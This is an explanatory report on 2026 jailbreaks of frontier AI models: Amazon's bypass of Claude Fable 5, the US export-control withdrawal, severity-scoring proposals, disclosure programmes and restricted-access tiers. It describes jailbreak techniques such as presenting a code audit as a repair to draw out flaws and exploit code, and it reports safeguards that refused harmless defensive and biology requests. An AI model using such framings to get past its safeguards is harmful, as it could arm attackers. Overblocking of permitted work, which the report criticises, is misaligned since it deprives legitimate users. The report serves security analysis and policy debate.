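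Nguyen and colleagues tested only small models, the oldest from 2023, so we can learn little about GPT-5.6 from their exact figures. Their last experiment applies more widely because it needed no jailbreak, and it suggests that tests that ask each question only once can miss harmful answers. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain harmful requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the stricter AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of those answers were incoherent or irrelevant, and picking the worst of 100 gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

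## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over severity, June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time. It acted in response to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, three days after the model went on sale. Nobody denied that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do something it had at first refused. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and there was no accepted method for deciding.

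### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders of important software, could use Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detected a risky request about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

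The first claim of a jailbreak came almost at once, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said the hacker had only coaxed the model past its refusals and that the classifiers, which work separately, had not been bypassed. Coaxing a model past its refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic was in effect arguing that this one was harmless, which screenshots cannot prove or disprove.

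Amazon's findings had much greater consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites several news reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. One unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

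On Friday, officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) points out that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night.

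The models stayed off for more than two weeks while Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

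### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

US export law also covers the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a company releases such technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

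Lutnick's order applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off. It said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Many businesses had built Fable 5 into their own software, so a request could come from a program working for someone Anthropic had never dealt with. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for such hidden connections.

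Lawyers doubted the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the release of technology, and that Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the model's parameters or code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, to restrict people from every country. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was at least plausible. But he noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already applied.

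Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the order at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had complained, and said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

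### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Amazon did not publish its report. The fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who set up the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon to reward outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic had sent her a copy and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as a repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

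Asking a model to fix code could help an attacker as well as a defender, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) makes this point and also reports Moussouris's view that defenders benefit more.

Anthropic's account changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns had already said that such proofs of concept were the main worry. Moussouris may have been describing the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the flaw. Even so, exploit code is closer to an attack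 than a list of flaws is, and Anthropic should have mentioned it from the start.

### The administration's case

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using a very capable hacking tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety argued in *AISN #75* that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks large enough to justify government intervention in any other technology.

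Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Amazon, the main source, was unusually credible because it had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose if Fable 5 failed, which gave it a reason to play the problem down.

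The administration also complained about Anthropic's behaviour. Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source familiar with the government's thinking, who said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix anything and said officials had given no details.

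Given what the government says it knew, a request for a short pause would have been reasonable, because a company can put a model back online after a few days but cannot undo a break-in. Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, so the officials were right that it could do something.

But the government has not published evidence for its central claim. Moussouris's description of the report mentions nothing close to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. An official told Axios that the government did not act against other companies' models because they were less capable than Mythos. That reason makes sense if the jailbreak released Mythos-level abilities, but not if it released only abilities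 that those models already had.

The government's motives were also suspect because earlier in the year it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of the company's models. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, who supports more regulation of AI, told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether national security was its real motive.

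### Anthropic's case: weaker models could do the same

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If these results are right, jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way gave an attacker nothing that a weaker model would not have provided.

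The results are strong evidence of what Amazon obtained, even though Anthropic ran the tests itself. They are weaker evidence of what the technique could have obtained, because Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about, which were either public or planted by the researchers. Finding out whether the bypass was dangerous would require trying it on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities at that level, but it does not describe such a test.

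Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux, a widely used operating system, and have it list every security flaw. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise. His view carries weight, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a test result.

### The experts' case: this was ordinary defensive work

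Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the researchers had not bypassed anything, because finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is routine work for defenders. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. She was also one of the experts who had spent years negotiating exemptions to an earlier export control, a 2013 international agreement on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that it covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks.

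Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, and about 100 by the next day, including staff of Adobe, Google, Nvidia and Zoom. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could still use others, including Chinese models that US export controls cannot restrict.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is good evidence of what defenders need but not of what Amazon found. She had read the paper herself, but Anthropic had chosen her. A source close to the administration complained to Axios that she was a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she was right about the code.

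The experts were clearly right that the same output helps both attackers and defenders, but that doesn't make the output harmless. A defender who learns of a flaw has to repair every affected system, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired system. This difference matters a great deal when only one model can find the flaw, but little when any model can.

Defenders were complaining about Fable 5's safeguards before the government intervened. The signatories recalled that security workers joked on launch day about how strict the protections were. People reported that the model would not do basic defensive tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

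The fallback limits the damage, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Defenders lose the difference in performance between the two models, which was very large on the Firefox test. The export order did more harm because it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners whom Anthropic had already vetted.

### Had the UK institute already found a broad jailbreak?

Anthropic claimed in its 12 June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. CNAS wrote two weeks later that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. The institute's own findings, quoted in Anthropic's system card, are more complicated than either summary.

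The institute attacked the final launch version of the cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit flaws. After about two more days, the same approach sometimes got the model, working as an agent, to carry out several steps of a malicious task. It did not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and thought that changes to the attack might make it succeed.

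Before the release, the institute had a broad jailbreak for questions and an unreliable one for agents. Anthropic's claim is correct by the definition in its system card, which requires a universal jailbreak to unblock most or all hacking tasks. CNAS is right about the speed but leaves out that the agent jailbreak was unreliable. Anthropic's statement is more misleading, because few readers would guess from it that a government tester had broken through within hours. The company also said that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign or minor results. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's findings, unless Anthropic meant only reports since the launch.

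Anthropic had expected the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did not last that long against single questions, though they did better against complete attacks. Other tests before the release were more favourable:

- In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two jailbreaks worked on individual tasks. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards and could not automate their attacks.
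- Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.
- One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards like Fable 5's, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

The institute warned that its times were not comparable with those from its tests of other models, so they do not show that Fable 5 was easier to break than GPT-5.5.

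Amazon's technique seems to have been much narrower than what the institute already had. The institute's unfinished work was a better reason to worry about Fable 5 than the report the government acted on.

### A fix that also blocked honest programmers

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sort requests by how dangerous they are. According to Anthropic's July list, the company blocks prohibited uses such as ransomware outright. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, until it can better identify the professionals who need it. Anthropic would like to allow most "low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks much of it as a safety margin. Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing known flaws, should normally get through.

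Amazon's work touched three of these categories. Amazon asked for a repair, which is benign. To make the repair, Fable 5 had to find flaws, which is low-risk if other models can find them too. In one case it also showed how to exploit a flaw, which comes close to the high-risk category. Anthropic described the result both as routine defensive work and as a borderline case for its safeguards, and the second description seems fairer.

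Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris was wrong that the technique could not be blocked, but she correctly predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defence.

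If Anthropic's account is right, the fix can have done little to stop attackers, because requests blocked by the classifier are answered by Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce Amazon's results. The fix makes much more sense if the technique could have led to something worse.

Sacks said the government demanded that Anthropic either fix one jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic understood the order to set a far stricter standard, under which even a narrow bypass would justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

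Experts consider it impossible to build a model whose safeguards can never be bypassed. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More examples make it more accurate, but no collection covers every possible request, so the model will always misclassify some. Moussouris gives a reason specific to hacking, which is that an attacker and a defender can send exactly the same request, so no one could tell them apart from the text alone. Blocking every such request would stop the attackers but would also deprive defenders of the tool.

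### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If companies cannot prevent every jailbreak, they and governments need a way to decide which ones are emergencies. Anthropic began drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

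An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain counts other AI models among the tools an attacker already has. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
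3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester has kept secret gets zero.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

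Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why these rules exist. In December 2021 the capability gain would have been high. But breadth would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, and discoverability would be zero if a trusted tester kept it secret. The total might then be fairly low, even though the flaw was in software used worldwide. An assessor could correct this by raising the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so. Today the capability gain would be zero, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 even if the technique were widely available online.

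The table applies the scale to Amazon's finding. Neither side published a score, so the entries are estimates based on their public statements.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models did the same | Very high, because it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, for the same reason |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Unclear, since the request was simple but the researchers did several steps by hand |
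| Discoverability | Not scored | High, if six companies found it separately within days |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Almost the whole dispute is about capability gain. This favours the scale, because both sides would at least have known which test to run. The test would have been to try the technique on harder code and compare the results with those of other models, which might have taken days rather than weeks.

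The scale would have helped less on the Friday of the order, when officials had a worrying report but nobody had run the test. An assessor might have started with a high score if they believed Amazon's warning, but would have stopped at zero if they believed Anthropic. Presumably a score can still be recalculated when the facts turn out to be wrong, despite the ban on lowering it, because early mistakes would otherwise be permanent.

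Measuring gain against existing tools also means that the least careful company partly determines how seriously everyone else has to take a jailbreak. When any developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, that model becomes one of the existing tools, and jailbreaks of better-protected models score lower from then on. The lower score is logical, since an attacker would simply use the less protected model. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

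### CNAS's four axes

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published the draft scale. The two lists overlap a good deal.

| What it measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
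| How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful axis that CNAS adds. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on a wide range of questions but often failed when the model had to carry out a long task. An assessor can record that difference directly on CNAS's axes, but would have to fit it into breadth or capability gain on Anthropic's scale.

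Anthropic's scale is more precise in other ways. CNAS does not say how to combine its axes into one score, and its list has no equivalent of Anthropic's stop at zero. However, CNAS's axes apply to any subject, including biological weapons, while Anthropic's cover only hacking.

CNAS also considers in more detail what should follow an assessment. A government could ask for a patch, require identity checks, cut off public access or help likely victims strengthen their defences. In June the government went almost directly from a phone call about a patch to the equivalent of cutting off access. Identity checks might have worked as a middle course if Anthropic had already had them, because it could have kept serving verified Americans.

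### Who should do the scoring?

Anthropic had the model, the logs and the staff to test Amazon's finding quickly. It also had a large financial stake in the result, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier and News Times puts its latest valuation at over $900 billion. A company in that position will be tempted to conclude that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, and under Anthropic's own scale that conclusion ends the assessment.

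CNAS would put two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, in charge of its proposed process for testing jailbreaks. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. When a member of Congress asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that such assessments were CAISI's job. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

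Kessler also told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not cooperate with the government before release. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result is effectively a licensing system. Under such a system, a government that scores jailbreaks in private could punish or spare a company based on whether it likes that company.

A biased score would do the most damage on the capability gain axis, but that axis is also one of the easiest for an outsider to check. A tester needs the report, the code and access to a few rival models, not the developer's logs. The developer could supply its records and dispute the result, while someone with no stake in the product decides the score. The UK institute is an obvious candidate for this role for British purposes. It had already found more than Amazon did, but it depends on companies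 for access and has no authority over the US government.

Amodei had accepted much of this argument before the order arrived. Rozenshtein quotes an essay from earlier that month in which Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a dangerous model "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. For now, developers still assess their own models. Anthropic reports in the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open whether it found any that it would rate as high severity.

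## Disclosure, restricted access and delayed releases, July to December 2026

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July 2026, it invited people outside the company to report new jailbreaks. It had said it expected many minor ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished attack suggested that worse ones were possible. Over the following months, Anthropic changed how it collected reports of jailbreaks, which customers could use its models' most dangerous abilities, and when it released new models.

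### Where to report a jailbreak

Security researchers can send Anthropic potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. The company promised to review them but did not mention payment when it announced the programme. Quartz (2026) lists the programme among several measures that Anthropic hoped would help the industry evaluate and respond to jailbreaks more consistently.

The programme probably does not cover some jailbreaks of Fable 5, such as getting it to write scam emails. The model's cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to stop theft from cryptocurrency wallets, attempts to bypass CAPTCHAs or scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of these uses, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Anthropic also does not object to users extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes.

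An older scheme, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offers rewards for universal jailbreaks that beat the constitutional classifiers. Anthropic also uses it to learn whether its monitoring detects participants while they are attacking, and to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. In 2023 some Discord users hid their prompts so that companies would not patch them, and a reward gives people like them a reason to disclose theirs.

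0DIN, a generative AI bounty programme separate from Anthropic's, also buys jailbreaks. After the June withdrawal, it announced that it had already held 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the widely publicised one, and that it expected to collect more once the model returned. 0DIN was advertising its own collection, and 11 minor jailbreaks would matter less than one serious one. But outsiders plausibly held working techniques that the public didn't know about.

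### Why software customs fit badly

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, and publication lets everyone else check their own systems. Anthropic points out that security specialists and the US government have long considered this kind of disclosure beneficial on balance, because it helps defenders more than attackers.

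The custom depends on a repair that works. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code, which removes the flaw from every computer that installs the update. A jailbreak exploits what a model learned in training, so nobody can point to a faulty line. In May 2025 Anthropic expected to deal with new jailbreaks quickly, partly by generating artificial examples that resembled them. This teaches a system to recognise similar attacks, but it is uncertain how similar they must be. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifier works "in over 99% of cases" against the exact technique that Amazon reported. Even a failure rate of one in 200 would be unusual for a software patch, and an attacker could exploit it by trying again.

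AI companies run their models on their own servers, so a new classifier protects every customer at once. This is an advantage over software that users have to update themselves, because many never do. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing a software flaw. Details of a repaired flaw are mostly useful against people who have not updated, whereas details of a blocked jailbreak may help someone find a variation that still works, possibly on another company's model. A careful researcher therefore has reason to stay silent after the deadline, but then loses the main means of making a company respond.

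iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, covers a December complaint from a researcher who in July had described several ways past the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher did this with colleagues from SEI CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may consider the jailbreak minor. Under the usual deadline for disclosing software flaws, though, the researcher could have published everything in October.

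Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted person has kept it confidential. This gives finders a mild reason to keep quiet, but it also means that Anthropic will rate the problem as less serious for as long as the finder stays quiet, even if the company is slow to reply.

### Pliny's jailbreak for every model

In late July the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who had posted the Fable 5 screenshots in June, claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all the leading models. Pliny withheld the technique, which was responsible if the claim was true but meant that outsiders could not test it. No developer or independent tester is known to have confirmed the claim.

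A few days later, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack its program tried. This is slight evidence against Pliny's claim but does not refute it, because the program built its attacks from known techniques and Pliny might have used new ones.

Anthropic could answer the June claim because it had examples to examine. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content from it. Such a review can miss a jailbreak if the reviewers' tools do not recognise its output as dangerous.

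The July claim had no visible effect. Fable 5 stayed on sale, and two weeks later Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards. In June, the model had come off the market within about a day of Amazon warning officials about a much narrower technique. Amazon had a written report and the government's attention, while Pliny offered the public only an assertion. Anthropic and the government could reasonably ignore an assertion, but they would have had to ignore it even if it was true. A neutral tester could have solved this problem by letting Pliny demonstrate the technique in private, and CNAS had proposed roughly that in June.

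### One model under two names

A company can limit the damage from successful jailbreaks by keeping its models' most dangerous abilities away from most customers. It can also give vetted customers a less restricted version, so that strict safeguards do not block their work. Anthropic does both by selling one model under two names.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company planned from the start to offer Mythos 5 to more than the first small group of defenders. By November it was doing so. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. They apply through the Cyber Verification Program for cybersecurity or the Life Sciences Verification Program for biomedical research. Mythos 5.2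 gives approved customers additional abilities at the same price as Fable 5.2, but it still has safeguards. The life sciences programme, for example, provides a different set of safeguards that permits more biology.

The best argument for this arrangement comes from the list of hacking tasks that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 as "high-risk dual use". The list includes penetration testing (being paid by a firm to break into its network), searching for flaws for bug bounties, and security tests of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. Professionals do all of this for a living, and attackers do it without permission. Anthropic writes that the difference is who does the work and under what authority.

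A classifier cannot determine from the text of a request whether the user's stated purpose is true. The attacker in Mexico, for example, claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty. A verification programme can check such a claim before the customer sends any requests.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Blue, gives vetted security professionals access to the same model with looser restrictions. GPT-6 Astra completes most requests for exploit code with this access and very few without it.

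### Who gets in

Anthropic invites organisations pursuing "beneficial applications" in the two fields to apply for Mythos. A hospital's research department or an established security company should find this easy to show. It is harder for an independent bug hunter, a student or a volunteer who maintains free software, even though such people find many important flaws. Daybreak Blue has individual members, so someone without an employer may have a better chance there. People without access to Mythos have to use Fable, where a weaker model answers risky requests.

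Vetting also cannot establish what a person will do later. One of the undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking hacking group that Anthropic reported in September had interned at a security company and would have looked respectable on an application form. Approved accounts are also especially valuable to thieves.

Restricted access is nevertheless probably the most useful change of this period. It lets a company keep strict filters on the public version while giving approved defenders a version that blocks less of their work. The company can also vet customers, which is difficult, instead of trying to judge a user's purpose from the text of a request alone, which is impossible.

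### Fewer blocked questions about biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version, with almost all biology questions blocked, including many from people who wanted to understand a blood test.

Anthropic spent several weeks in July and early August rewriting the biology classifier's rules. It described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that biology "fallbacks" to a weaker model had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology after the change, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

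Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to dangerous and dual-use requests. If it does, then about 85% of the biology requests that the old classifier blocked must have been harmless. That is a lot of harmless requests to block for a safety margin, although the users still got an answer from another model.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic says it blocks them because good and bad research can look identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone who wanted to make a weapon could present the work as similar research.

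Anthropic also had a stronger reason for caution than with Amazon's technique. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, so a jailbreak of the biology safeguards would provide a capability gain.

The change could plausibly have made Fable 5 easier to jailbreak, because with a narrower margin a harmful request needs less disguise to look harmless. But the new classifier also had better examples of harmful and harmless requests, so it may distinguish them more accurately. Anthropic wrote that it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but it published no before-and-after figures, which would have settled the question.

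### Two different pauses

On 30 November Dario Amodei revealed that Anthropic had been holding models back. Press reports did not distinguish between several decisions made for different reasons. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release, but the passages quoted from Amodei's essay show that the six weeks applied to training.

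| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining of the next model | Security of the model's parameters, and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

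Only the first of these decisions is directly about jailbreaks. Amodei wrote that misuse classifiers, the filters a jailbreaker has to get past, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This had delayed some launches. He did not name them in that passage, and it is unclear whether Fable 5.2, which went on sale on 9 November, was one of them.

The training delay was meant to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. According to a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Better security would prevent criminals from stealing the model and running it without safeguards, but it would not stop customers from jailbreaking the public version.

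The release pause was a change of policy for Anthropic. In June it had released Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin instead of waiting for better biology safeguards, but by November it preferred to wait. One possible reason is that a wide margin makes up for an imprecise classifier by blocking more harmless questions, which does not help much against someone who can disguise a dangerous one.

Some readers were suspicious. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% on the news. These doubts mostly concern the training delay. The release pause is harder to explain as publicity, because a company loses sales when it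 postpones a finished product. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

The release pause is weak because it binds only Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, with the company's highest rating for cyber capability, so an attacker did not have to wait for Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require every frontier developer to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators and slow down when necessary. Amodei was also open to a rule that would block the deployment of new models until they had matching safeguards. Such a rule would make resistance to jailbreaks a legal condition of sale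 and would require someone to set the standard for sufficient resistance.

### What the filters held back in December

The next day, the UK AI Security Institute published results that show the capabilities OpenAI's filters now restrict. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for a model to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, had reviewed its design.

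Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last much longer.

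Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. More importantly for jailbreaking, the institute had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The test required no jailbreak, so it is not evidence that OpenAI's filters are weak.

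In July, a successful jailbreak of Sol would have given an attacker a model that could break into small, poorly defended networks. A successful jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra might give an attacker one that can break into a carefully built network for less than $200. FAR.AI estimated in July that finding a universal jailbreak for Sol with its program would cost more than $14,000, about as much as 80 of these attacks. If Astra is at least as well protected, jailbreaking it would cost far more than using it to break into a single network. But the attacker would pay for the jailbreak only once and could then use it on one network after another until OpenAI notices.

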